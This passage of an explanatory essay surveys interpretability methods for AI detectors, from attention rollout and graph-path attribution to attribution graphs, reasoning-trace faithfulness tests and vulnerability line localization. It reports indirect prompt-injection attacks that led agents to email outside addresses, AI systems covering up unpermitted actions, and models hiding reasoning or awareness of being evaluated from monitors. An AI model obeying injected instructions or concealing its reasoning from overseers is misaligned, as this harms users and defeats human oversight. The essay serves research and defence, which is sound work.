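The ⁺ is meant to remove evidence against the verdict, but it can fail. In the four-token detector, *attached* has a negative gradient and negative relevance, so their product is positive and the word keeps a small positive score, about 2% of the score for *urgent*. Multiplying the gradient by the weight instead gives −0.075, which the ⁺ would remove. Real detectors have long value vectors and many layers, so the two signs won't always match like this. A builder who uses the method should still check words known to be harmless.

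Chefer and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier using 50,000 photographs. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If an explanation is good, accuracy should fall quickly when they mask the most relevant pixels first and slowly when they mask the least relevant first.

| Explanation | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
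|---|---|---|
| Plain attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Relevance propagation without attention gradients | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| Gradient × relevance, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Gradient × relevance, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 |

When the most relevant pixels were removed first, using gradients and relevance in the last layer alone worked better than rollout through every layer. On that test, then, knowing how the weights affected the verdict helped more than tracing them through earlier layers. Doing both gave a further small improvement. Relevance propagation without gradients did worse than plain attention on both tests.

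These numbers come from images with masked pixels, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies to them. On text, Chefer and colleagues compared the highlights for a BERT model with passages people marked in film reviews. Their method matched the human choices best, but that is evidence only of plausibility.

### Paths in graph detectors

Some detectors classify the nodes of a graph rather than texts. The nodes might be computers, with an edge wherever one has logged in to another. In a graph attention network, each layer updates a node's vector with a weighted average of its own vector and those of its neighbours. After two layers, a node's vector contains information from nodes up to two edges away.

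People usually explain such a network by averaging each edge's attention weight over the layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that this ignores where an edge lies on the way to the flagged node. Their alternative, GATT, multiplies the weights along each path from the edge to the flagged node, then adds up the paths. For a network with L layers and a flagged node v, the score of the edge from node i to node j is

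φ = Σ_m [A(L) × … × A(m+1)]_vj × [A(m)]_ji

Here m runs from 1 to L, and A(m) contains the attention weights of layer m. The first factor is the total weight of all routes information can take from j to v in the remaining layers, and the second is the edge's own weight in layer m. When m = L, no layers remain, so the first factor is 1 if the edge ends at v and 0 otherwise.

In their example, a two-layer network classifies node 27, and we want to score the edge from node 40 to node 27. The edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Information can cross it in the second layer, which contributes 0.25. It can also cross in the first layer and then remain at node 27 during the second, where the node's weight on itself is 0.25. This contributes 0.25 × 0.9, so the edge's score is

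0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475

A plain average of the two layers gives 0.575. This includes the full weight of 0.9, even though the second layer loses three quarters of what crossed the edge in the first.

The average can be even less accurate for distant edges. Node 70 is connected to node 40 but not to node 27. Suppose the edge from 70 to 40 had a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Its average would be 0.9, compared with 0.575 for the nearer edge, from 40 to 27. But information that reaches node 40 in the second layer arrives too late to affect node 27, so only the edge's first-layer weight matters. GATT multiplies that weight by the nearer edge's second-layer weight, which gives 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23.

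Shin and colleagues tested whether high-scoring edges mattered to the output. They picked 100 random nodes per dataset. For each edge that could affect one of these nodes, they set the edge's raw attention score to 0 before the softmax and recorded how much confidence in the original prediction fell. The table gives the correlation between that drop and the edge's score on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. GAT and GATv2 are two designs of graph attention network.

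| Two-layer network | GATT | Layer average | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.85 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| GATv2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Across all seven datasets, GATT's correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 for two-layer GATs, compared with 0.08 to 0.37 for the average. For GATv2, GATT's correlations were only 0.05 to 0.27. GATT still predicted which edges would change GATv2's prediction on Cora, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.62 for the average. So in GATv2 it identified the few decisive edges but gave a poor estimate of how much confidence each edge supplied. Shin and colleagues left a systematic study of different attention designs for future work.

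The test also favours methods based on attention, because it changes attention weights rather than removing the edge. An edge whose raw score is set to 0 still receives some attention. The change lowers the edge's weight if the score was positive and raises it if the score was negative, so for some edges the test may have done the opposite of what Shin and colleagues intended.

They also used artificial graphs with a known right answer. In one, the task depends on the path from an infected node to the target, which resembles the attack paths that security teams look for in system logs. In a three-layer GAT, the AUROC for separating edges on the true path from other edges was 0.998 for GATT and 0.88 for the average. In a three-layer GATv2, it was 0.86 for GATT and 0.47 for the average. In the other graph, the right answer was a small house-shaped pattern, and FastDnX, which doesn't use attention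 weights, scored 0.99 on both networks, compared with 0.96 for GATT.

Both parts of GATT, multiplying weights along each path and adding up the paths, contribute to these results. On Cora, with three-layer GATs, GATT's correlation with lost confidence was 0.86. Adding up the edge's weights without multiplying along the path reduced it to 0.64, and averaging over paths instead of adding them up reduced it to 0.69.

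Like rollout, GATT leaves out the value vectors and doesn't show whether an edge raised or lowered the detector's output. If a login from a trusted server lowered a computer's threat score, GATT could still give that edge a high attribution score, and an analyst might mistake the login for part of the attack.

### Paths through generated text

When a detector writes out its reasoning before its verdict, information can also travel through that reasoning. For example, *urgent* might affect the word *pressure* in the reasoning, which then affects the verdict. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VTRACE, a method for tracing such paths in models that answer questions about images.

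VTRACE first computes how much each token contributes directly to each later one. This direct score combines attention weights with values, and measures how well a token's contribution aligns with the total update that the later token receives from attention. The method drops negative contributions and averages the rest over all layers. If Ŵ is the matrix of direct scores, divided by its largest entry, the total over all direct and indirect paths is

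R = Ŵ + Ŵ² + Ŵ³ + … = (I − Ŵ)⁻¹ − I

The nth power of Ŵ covers paths of n steps. The series ends because a token can affect only later tokens. If *urgent* has a direct score of 0.1 on the verdict and 0.5 on *pressure*, and *pressure* has a direct score of 0.8 on the verdict, then the total score of *urgent* on the verdict is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

In one example, the important evidence is a police officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th of the image's 176 patches by direct score. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. The evidence reached the answer through many weak paths, by way of words such as *wearing* and *badge*.

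Yuan and colleagues compared the methods by blurring the image in steps, starting with the patches each method ranked highest, and measuring how fast the model's original response became unlikely. In some tests they also removed words from the question. The table shows the results on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. Lower scores are better. AttnLRP is a newer form of relevance propagation.

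| Model and what they removed | Rollout | AttnLRP | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, image only | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.303 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, image and question | 0.245 | 0.132 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, image only | 0.439 | 0.384 | 0.352 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, image and question | 0.273 | 0.219 | 0.180 |

VTRACE beat rollout in all four comparisons, although another method, FlashTrace, did slightly better than VTRACE on the second row, with 0.101. On a set of visual puzzles, however, rollout did slightly better than VTRACE, scoring 0.622 to 0.617, where higher is better. For this test, Yuan and colleagues restored patches to a fully blurred image and measured how fast InternVL3.5-8B's response recovered.

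The indirect paths account for much of VTRACE's advantage. In an ablation that removed parts of both image and question, leaving out these paths worsened the score from 0.187 to 0.273. For a detector, though, the measure has the drawback that it covers the likelihood of the whole response. A word in an email could rank highly because it shaped the wording of the reasoning, even if the verdict would have been the same without it.

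### Attribution graphs

Unlike the methods so far, which trace tokens or positions, attribution graphs trace features. These are patterns of activity inside a model that researchers can often match to a concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the method, which replaces the small networks between attention steps with a "cross-layer transcoder" trained to approximate their output using features that are easier to interpret. Each node in the graph is a feature, and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method public, describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's internal steps.

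The first graphs did not explain the attention weights. The researchers wanted to divide a feature's activity exactly among its sources, which requires contributions that add up. Values pass through attention additively if the weights are constant. But the weights are computed by multiplying queries and keys and then applying a softmax, and neither step is additive. The researchers therefore computed the weights on the real input and treated them as fixed.

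Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) admit in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. Their model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt* with *Sally*. The original graph has a strong edge from the first *Sally* to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why attention went to that word rather than another.

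A raw attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Suppose a phishing detector is updating the position of a link, where a "web address" feature has a strength of 2. At an earlier position, "threat" has a strength of 1.5 and "company name" a strength of 1. If the head's learned matrices give "web address" a match value of 0.6 with "threat" and −0.2 with "company name", the pairs contribute 2 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.8 and 2 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.4, so the raw score is 1.4. The head would put weight on the earlier position mainly because a threat appears there.

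Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which heads carried each edge. This is hard when two features are several layers apart, because information can pass through any head or skip attention in each layer. With eight heads per layer, crossing six layers gives 9⁶ combinations, more than half a million. They avoided the problem by extracting features at every layer, so that each edge crosses just one. However, contributions through the small networks are then no longer additive and may hold only for the particular prompt.

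For *Aunt Sally*, the new method found heads that matched features for names, and specifically for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at *Sally*, only where those heads computed their attention. The model stopped repeating *Sally* and predicted generic aunt names. This is much stronger evidence than a path alone, because they changed the supposed cause and saw the predicted effect. They had to intervene on about 3–10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. Self-repair had therefore probably hidden part of the effect.

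The method explains raw scores better than final weights. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a word can get a large weight because the alternatives had low scores. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of those alternatives, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. Some of their graphs also end in "error nodes", which stand for activity that the extracted features don't capture. Their evidence comes from a handful of prompts given to one model, and none of the prompts is a detection task.

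A later method, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), also explains why each head attends where it does. It needs only one run of the original model, with no replacement components. That removes one source of error, since a graph of a replacement model can be wrong about the model it replaces. (Researchers have also traced circuits in a detector of faulty code, which a later section covers.)

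### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team worked for years towards a complete account of how neural networks produce their behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now focuses on research that can help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and safety work increasingly needed interpretability.

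One reason is that less of models' thinking appears in what they write. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's report that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people who rely on reading a model's output will miss more problems, and tools that inspect its internal activity will matter more.

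The other reason is a growing need to investigate incidents. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its context led to the decision. An analyst asks much the same questions about a flagged email, and an answer can be useful without a full map of the model's network.

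The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a vector of activity in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped uncover cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write this down. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

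Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata is more optimistic about complete accounts, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters, though Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds, tracing a detector's decision through its neurons could become practical, but for now an analyst can expect only partial answers.

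### The same path with opposite verdicts

Another experiment by Kamath and colleagues shows why even an accurate path may not explain a decision. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered yes. When they changed *yellow* to *red*, it answered no. In both cases, information followed the same path from *banana* to the position of the colour word, where it then affected the answer.

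One group of heads was active when the colour fitted the object, and another when it did not. Kamath and colleagues increased a "red" feature and reduced a "yellow" one in the input to these heads while the text still said *yellow*. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from yes to no. Rollout averages over heads, so it could miss this difference and give almost the same path for the true statement and the false one.

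The heads seemed to check directly whether "banana" and the colour in the question fitted together. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare the two colours, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads did a similar job for *18+5=23*, apparently without the model first calculating the sum. The path fits either procedure, so it could not have shown which one the model used.

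A phishing detector might likewise have a strong path from the name of a bank to the web address in a link. An analyst would then know that information about the name reached the address's position. The score might depend on whether the address belongs to the bank, or the detector might give high scores to any email containing both a bank's name and a link. To tell these apart, a researcher could replace the address with the bank's real one and check whether the score falls and whether different heads become active.

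## Whether a detector's written reasoning gives its real reasons

Some detectors are language models that write out reasons for their verdicts. For a phishing email, such a detector might write that the sender claims to be a bank but the link leads to another company's site, and then label the email "phishing". If this reasoning trace is faithful, it shows whether the detector compared the web address with the bank, which an attention path does not show. But the model generates the trace token by token like any other text, so the trace could also be a plausible explanation for a decision the model reached in some other way.

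### How a detector learns to write reasons

GuardReasoner is a family of language models that flag harmful requests to AI systems and harmful responses from them. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes its two-stage training. The training data consist of 127,465 examples, each with a reasoning trace and three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the AI system complied or refused, and whether its response is harmful. GuardReasoner first learns to reproduce the trace followed by the labels. It then learns to prefer traces that end in the correct verdict.

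In use, the model receives an item with instructions, then writes a trace and a verdict. An operator who needs a score can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "harmful" when it writes the verdict. The log normally contains the item, the trace, the verdict and perhaps the score, but not the vectors or attention weights that the model computed.

The traces in the training data support the correct labels, and neither stage checks whether a trace matches the calculation that produced the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg saw a similar problem in models trained on human explanations.

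### Reasons before and after the verdict

A language model writes from left to right, so its written reasoning can influence the verdict only if it comes first. The order is easy to overlook in a log. If a detector fills in a "verdict" field and then a "reason" field, it has already settled the verdict when it starts writing the reason. Putting the reason first would allow it to influence the verdict but wouldn't guarantee that it does.

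*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, a detector that reaches its verdict without writing its reasoning and can reconstruct a reasoning trace on request. It learned from a "teacher" model that does write its reasoning. The reconstructed traces were close in meaning to the teacher's, with a semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89, but this doesn't show that they match what happened inside LR-Guard.

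LR-Guard also lists the words that make a prompt unsafe, and an interface could highlight them. The highlights would look like an attention heatmap, although the model generated the list of words as text.

Na suggests a similar arrangement, in which a small classifier gives all the verdicts and a separate model writes a rationale only when an auditor asks for one. This saves a lot of computing, but the rationale can at best be a good guess about why the classifier flagged the item.

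### Planting a hint

One way to test a trace is to plant a hint in the input. Researchers run the model with and without the hint and pick out the cases in which the hint changed the answer. In those cases, they know the hint was a real cause of the answer and can check whether the trace mentions it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several such studies, which count a trace as unfaithful if the model used the hint without acknowledging it. The titles of two of them summarize the result: *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025).

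To test a phishing detector's written reasoning, a researcher could add the line *Our security team has already checked this message* to 200 phishing emails. Suppose the verdict changes from "phishing" to "legitimate" on 60 of them, but the written reasoning mentions the line in only 15 of those 60 cases. In the other 45, the reasoning seems to leave out what changed the verdict.

Some of the 60 verdicts might have changed even without the hint, because these models usually pick their words partly at random. If 5% of verdicts change between runs on the same input, about 10 of the 200 would change by chance. The researcher should therefore also run the emails several times without the hint.

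A good result on this test applies only to the kind of hint the researcher planted. A detector that always reports the line about the security team could still leave out a shortcut it learned in training, such as the Enron one. The researcher would have to suspect that shortcut before planting it as a hint.

### Changing the trace

Researchers can also edit the trace and see whether the verdict changes. In the bank example, they could replace the claim that the link leads to another company's site with a claim that it leads to the bank's own. If the verdict changes to "legitimate", it depended on that sentence. If it stays the same, the model may have ignored the trace, but it may also have noticed the error, since the email itself is still part of the input. Cutting the trace short has the same problem, because the model may be able to work out the missing steps internally. (Some of the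 studies that Wang and colleagues cite instead remove the knowledge behind a step from the model's parameters, so that the model can't fall back on it.)

Text placed in a model's reasoning can have a large effect on what it does. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied attacks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and banking apps. The attackers hid instructions in the material these tools returned. Dong and colleagues began the agent's reasoning for it with a few sentences saying, in effect, that it had just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. When they did this on every turn, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.2% to 3.6% for the model Qwen3-8B, and from 34.6% to zero for the larger Qwen3.5-27B. A warning in Qwen3-8B's general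 instructions reduced the share only to 38.8%, although that warning was worded differently.

Those sentences came from the researchers, so the experiment shows that a trace can influence a model, but not how much the model's own traces influence it.

Na had GuardReasoner write several new traces for each item and took a majority vote of the resulting verdicts, which changed the final verdict on only 5.08% of items. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), Na repeated the test on a version of GuardReasoner that also handles images. Two traces for the same item led to different verdicts in 2.5% of cases for text and 7.8% for images. The length of a trace had almost no correlation with whether the verdict was right (−0.03).

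Na also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to recognise a "harmful" verdict at the moment GuardReasoner gives it. The probe's confidence was about 0.67 at both the start and the end of the reasoning trace. Na concludes that the verdict is largely settled before the model writes the trace, and that the trace justifies it afterwards.

That may be true, but resampling is a weak test of it, because new traces from the same model probably make much the same points. If every trace for an email has a sentence about the mismatch between the bank and the link, the verdict will stay the same even if it depends entirely on that sentence. The probe result is also inconclusive. An average confidence of 0.67 at both points could hide rises on some items and falls on others, and a model may not use information that a probe can find in it.

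Another of Na's findings even fits the opposite view. In the version for images, 99.8% of the scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. One possible reason is that the trace usually ends with a conclusion, which the model then simply repeats as its verdict. In that case the verdict would depend heavily on the trace. (Whatever the cause, such scores make it hard to choose a threshold. When Na allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless items, GuardReasoner caught about 10% of the harmful ones, compared with 44.8% for a small classifier that writes nothing.)

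In the cleanest comparison, Na trained the same small language model twice on the same data, once with reasoning traces and once with only the labels. The average F1 was 81.35 with traces and 81.42 without, so the traces did not improve accuracy on these benchmarks. The model trained with traces may still rely on them, since equally accurate models can reach their verdicts differently.

Na adds that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help much, and expects traces to help more when a policy has several steps or interacting rules. The next test would be better run on a detector that has to apply a rule, an exception and an exception to the exception, preferably with edited traces.

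### Removing concepts inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a vector inside a model into a large number of features, most of them inactive at any one time. They call these features concepts. Their test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and have it answer directly, then record which concepts are active where it gives the answer.
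2. Have the model write a trace first, then record the active concepts at the same point.
3. Find the concepts that were active both times.
4. Return to the direct answer, remove the shared concepts from the model's vector, and measure how much the probability of the answer falls.

The fall is

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removal)

If a detector gave "phishing" a probability of 0.90 before the removal and 0.35 after it, Δp would be 0.55. Wang and colleagues treat a high Δp as evidence that the trace is faithful, and a Δp near zero as a possible sign that the model made up its reasons after the decision.

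They ran the test on five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using questions about mathematics, logic and science. Removing the shared concepts had a large effect, while removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts had almost none. For Qwen3-8B on logic questions, removing the shared concepts had 96% of the effect of removing every active concept.

The similarity between the active concepts in the two runs hardly predicted this effect. Among the examples with above-median similarity, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with 50% expected by chance. Finding the same concepts in both runs is therefore no substitute for removing them. Δp also depends on the layer, and in Llama 3.1 8B it could differ by as much as 0.3 between adjacent layers.

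Wang and colleagues then compared the traces with automatically generated descriptions of the concepts. Some concepts with a large effect on the answer did not appear in the trace, and some of what the model wrote did not match any of its most active concepts. These findings come from case studies, so they show that such mismatches occur but not how often.

Δp has a serious weakness as a measure of faithfulness. If a model ignored its trace completely, its vector at the answer would be nearly the same with and without the trace, so almost every active concept would count as shared. Removing all of these concepts would greatly lower the probability of the answer, and the model would get an excellent score for a trace that did nothing. Wang and colleagues also kept only the questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the trace, to separate faithfulness from gains in accuracy.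 This excludes the cases where the trace most clearly made a difference.

The test is better at showing which concepts a direct answer depends on. A detector's builder could use it to find influential concepts that never appear in the traces, such as a particular company's email footer, and then check them by changing the emails.

### Naming a risk without acting on it

Even a reasoning trace that correctly describes an attack may have little effect on what the model does next. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received a hidden instruction and a probe of its internal state had flagged it. The turns came from banking and travel tasks in which attacks were especially likely to succeed. GPT-5.4 sorted the turns into three groups based on the agent's reasoning and action in each.

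| Reasoning and action | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named the risk, but did not defend successfully | 298 | 47.0% |
| Did not discuss the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Named the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

In this sample, the agent did not resist the attack in about two-thirds of the turns where the log contained a warning about untrusted content (298 of 438), so an analyst could not have relied on the warning as a sign that the agent had resisted.

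The second group includes 26 turns with no reasoning. In this group, the traces left out information about the attack that the probe found inside the model. These traces may still be faithful, because the agent may not have used that information.

Sometimes the agent's reasoning was unrelated to its action. In one run, the user asked for a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sundays. Dong and colleagues had started the agent's reasoning with their warning, and the agent then compared restaurants, chose one and wrote that it would provide the details. It then sent an email to an outside address, as the attacker wanted, though it had not mentioned an email anywhere in its reasoning.

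Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, conclude from these figures that researchers should distinguish between a model receiving an injected instruction, recognising it as an attack, and obeying it. A detector that writes reasons needs a similar distinction, because it could list every warning sign in an email and still label the email "legitimate". A simple program can find this particular mismatch by searching the log for traces that describe a threat but end in a verdict of "legitimate".

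The percentages probably don't carry over to other models. Qwen3-8B is a small model from April 2025, and attacks succeeded against it far more often than against newer and larger models. Across the full range of tasks, the attack success rate was 24.1% for Qwen3-8B and 0.4% for GLM-5.2.

### The case for using traces

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that an AI system's written reasoning gives people a rare opportunity to notice when the system intends to misbehave. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and recommend monitoring the reasoning alongside other safety methods.

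Dong and colleagues' data support this. When the agent named the risk and acted safely on a turn, the attack eventually failed 92.9% of the time. These turns made up 47.8% of all turns on which the attack eventually failed. The two figures imply that the attack failed on about 43% of the 634 turns overall, and on about 29% of the turns outside this group. A defensive trace with a matching action was therefore a strong sign of safety, but its absence was much less informative. Some of this predictive value came from the action, which GPT-5.4 also saw.

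A reasoning trace can also help an analyst even when it doesn't give the detector's real reasons. If the detector writes that a link leads to another company's site, the analyst can check the link. If the claim is true, it is evidence that the email is phishing, even if the detector based its decision on the footer. But the analyst can learn little from the claim about how the detector will treat the next email.

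A trace is most likely to be informative when the model couldn't have solved the problem without writing it, because the necessary steps must then appear in some form. But frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better prediction of text in a model's initial training and to some changes in design. It also reports that later training can make models better at controlling what their traces contain. OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect indicators, but expects traces to become harder to monitor as models improve. For simple moderation, where Na's classifiers did as well without traces, an analyst already has little reason to assume the written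 steps were necessary.

### What traces and attention paths leave out

A trace can include reasons that an attention path can't show, such as that an official web address made an email less suspicious, or that a request for a password matters only because of the link below it. An attention path has no negative values, so it can't show that something lowered suspicion, and it doesn't show what a head did with the information it moved. But the path consists of numbers the model used in its calculation, while a trace can describe a comparison the model never made.

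Attention weights and written reasoning can both leave out a decisive input. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to use pronouns while giving them almost no attention, and in hint tests, some models use a hint without mentioning it. Agreement between the two is therefore only weak evidence of the detector's real reasons, particularly because mentioning part of an email may itself increase the model's attention to that part.

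Attention can be hard to interpret alongside written reasoning, as Na's measurements on the image version of GuardReasoner show. When the detector gave its verdict, only about 6% of its attention was on the image, although an even spread would have put 47% there. Na suspects that the detector makes little use of the image, but notes that attention alone can't prove this. The detector could have described the image in its written reasoning and then based the verdict on that description, in which case the verdict would still depend heavily on the image.

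Two experiments could separate these possibilities. In the first, a researcher would replace the image but keep the original trace. If the verdict changes, the image affects it directly. In the second, the researcher would restore the original image and insert a trace written about a different image. If the verdict changes, it depends on the written description.

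## Vulnerability detectors checked against the known faulty lines

Faulty code often comes with an approximate record of which lines are at fault, whereas phishing emails have no such record of the words that make them phishing. When programmers repair a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit), the project's history records the lines they changed, and researchers can compare those lines with the ones a heatmap highlights. Big-Vul, a widely used dataset of C and C++ code, contains 188,636 functions (named blocks of code) from 348 open-source projects, and 10,900 of these functions are vulnerable.

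The lines changed in a fix are an imperfect guide to the fault. If the fix only adds a missing check, no existing line is clearly at fault, and programmers sometimes tidy up unrelated lines in the same change. Comparing a heatmap with the faulty lines directly measures whether its highlights would help a programmer find the fault, but a match doesn't prove that the heatmap faithfully explains the detector's decision.

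### From a flagged function to a ranking of lines

*LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) uses attention weights to rank lines of code, and later studies use its method as a baseline. Its detector builds on CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on code, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The detector reads up to 512 tokens of a function and gives the whole function one score, so a flagged function is probably vulnerable, but the score doesn't show where.

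The method ranks lines by the attention weights of the first layer. It adds up the attention that each token receives from all positions and heads, then adds up the token totals in each line. This favours long lines. If a harmless line has 12 tokens that each receive 2% of the attention, and the faulty line has five that each receive 4%, the harmless line scores 24% and the faulty one 20%. The harmless line ranks higher even though each of its tokens received half as much attention.

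In the first layer, each position still contains only its own token, so the attention weights are easy to assign to lines of code. But the detector's output also depends on the eleven later layers and on the values that the weights multiply, and the ranking uses neither.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn report a top-10 accuracy 12–25% higher than that of their baseline methods. Top-10 accuracy is the share of vulnerable functions with at least one faulty line among the ten highest-ranked. This measure is generous for short functions, since any ranking of a ten-line function succeeds.

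### Detection Alignment

Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, use the scores of all lines instead of only the top ten. Each line l has a relevance r between 0 and 1 from the heatmap, and a label g that is 1 if the line is faulty and 0 if it isn't. Detection Alignment (DA) is a version of the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap of two sets by their union:

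DA = Σ min(r_l, g_l) / Σ max(r_l, g_l)

Suppose the four lines of a function have relevances of 1.0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the third line is faulty. The numerator is the faulty line's relevance, 0.5. In the denominator, the faulty line counts as 1 instead of 0.5, so the sum is 1.0 + 0.2 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.5 and DA is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. In one real function, the fault is a call to *strcpy*, which copies text without checking that it fits into the available memory. That line had a relevance of 0.3538 and the other lines had a total of 7.3921, so DA is 0.3538 / 8.3921, or 0.042.

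Pintore and colleagues trained three transformer detectors on each of three datasets and tested them on Big-Vul. The table gives the results for the detectors trained on Big-Vul, with relevance computed from attention and from two attribution methods.

| Detector | F1 | DA, first-layer attention | DA, last-layer attention | DA, AttnLRP | DA, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
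| LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

The alignment is low for every detector and method, and it is only weakly related to accuracy. Detectors trained on another dataset, Devign, had an F1 of only 0.10 to 0.13 on Big-Vul, but their first-layer attention had a DA of 0.118 to 0.134.

Pintore and colleagues give no baseline for the DA of 0.12, but we can estimate one. A heatmap that gives every line a relevance of 1 has a DA equal to the share of faulty lines. *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Localization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of Big-Vul in which the average function has 60 lines, four of them faulty, so the baseline would be about 0.07. The real heatmaps score only a little higher.

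DA can be low even when the faulty line ranks first. If one faulty line has a relevance of 1 and 19 harmless lines have 0.3 each, DA is 1 / 6.7, or 0.15. DA also counts every vulnerable function the detector misses as 0, so it mixes the quality of the highlights with the detector's ability to find such functions.

The detectors read only the first 510 tokens of a function, and 426 of the vulnerable test functions, about 40%, were longer than that. If the faulty line comes after that point, no heatmap could highlight it, and a correct flag must have come from something else.

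### Unfaithful highlights or a shortcut

When the highlights miss the fault, the detector may still have used the faulty line, in which case the heatmap is unfaithful. Or the heatmap may be right, and the detector relied on a harmless line that happens to appear alongside vulnerable code in its training data. A builder would need a better explanation method in the first case and a better detector in the second, but DA could be equally low in both.

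Pintore and colleagues favour the view that the detector relies on a shortcut, though they acknowledge that explanation methods have shortcomings of their own. In the *strcpy* example, a detector trained on Devign gave more relevance to lines such as a call to *memcpy*, another copying command. In Devign's vulnerable functions, *memcpy* occurs 766 times, while *strcpy* appears in only 36 of the functions. This suggests that the detector learned to associate *memcpy* with vulnerability, but *memcpy* may be just as common in the harmless functions, in which case it would not predict the label.

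Editing the function can settle the question. A researcher first repairs only the fault. Then, starting again from the original function, the researcher rewrites the highlighted harmless line without changing what the program does, for example by renaming a variable.

| Does repairing the fault lower the score? | Does rewriting the highlighted line lower the score? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
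| yes | no | the detector uses the fault, and the heatmap is unfaithful |
| no | yes | the detector relies on a shortcut, and the heatmap shows it |
| no | no | the detector relies on something the heatmap doesn't show |
| yes | yes | the detector uses both |

The edited function is still working code, so this test mostly avoids the unnatural inputs that ablations of text can produce. But a repair usually adds a check, and a detector that has only learned what repairs look like would also lower its score. If the function contains several shortcuts, rewriting one of them may leave the score unchanged. Trying several repairs and several rewrites is therefore worthwhile.

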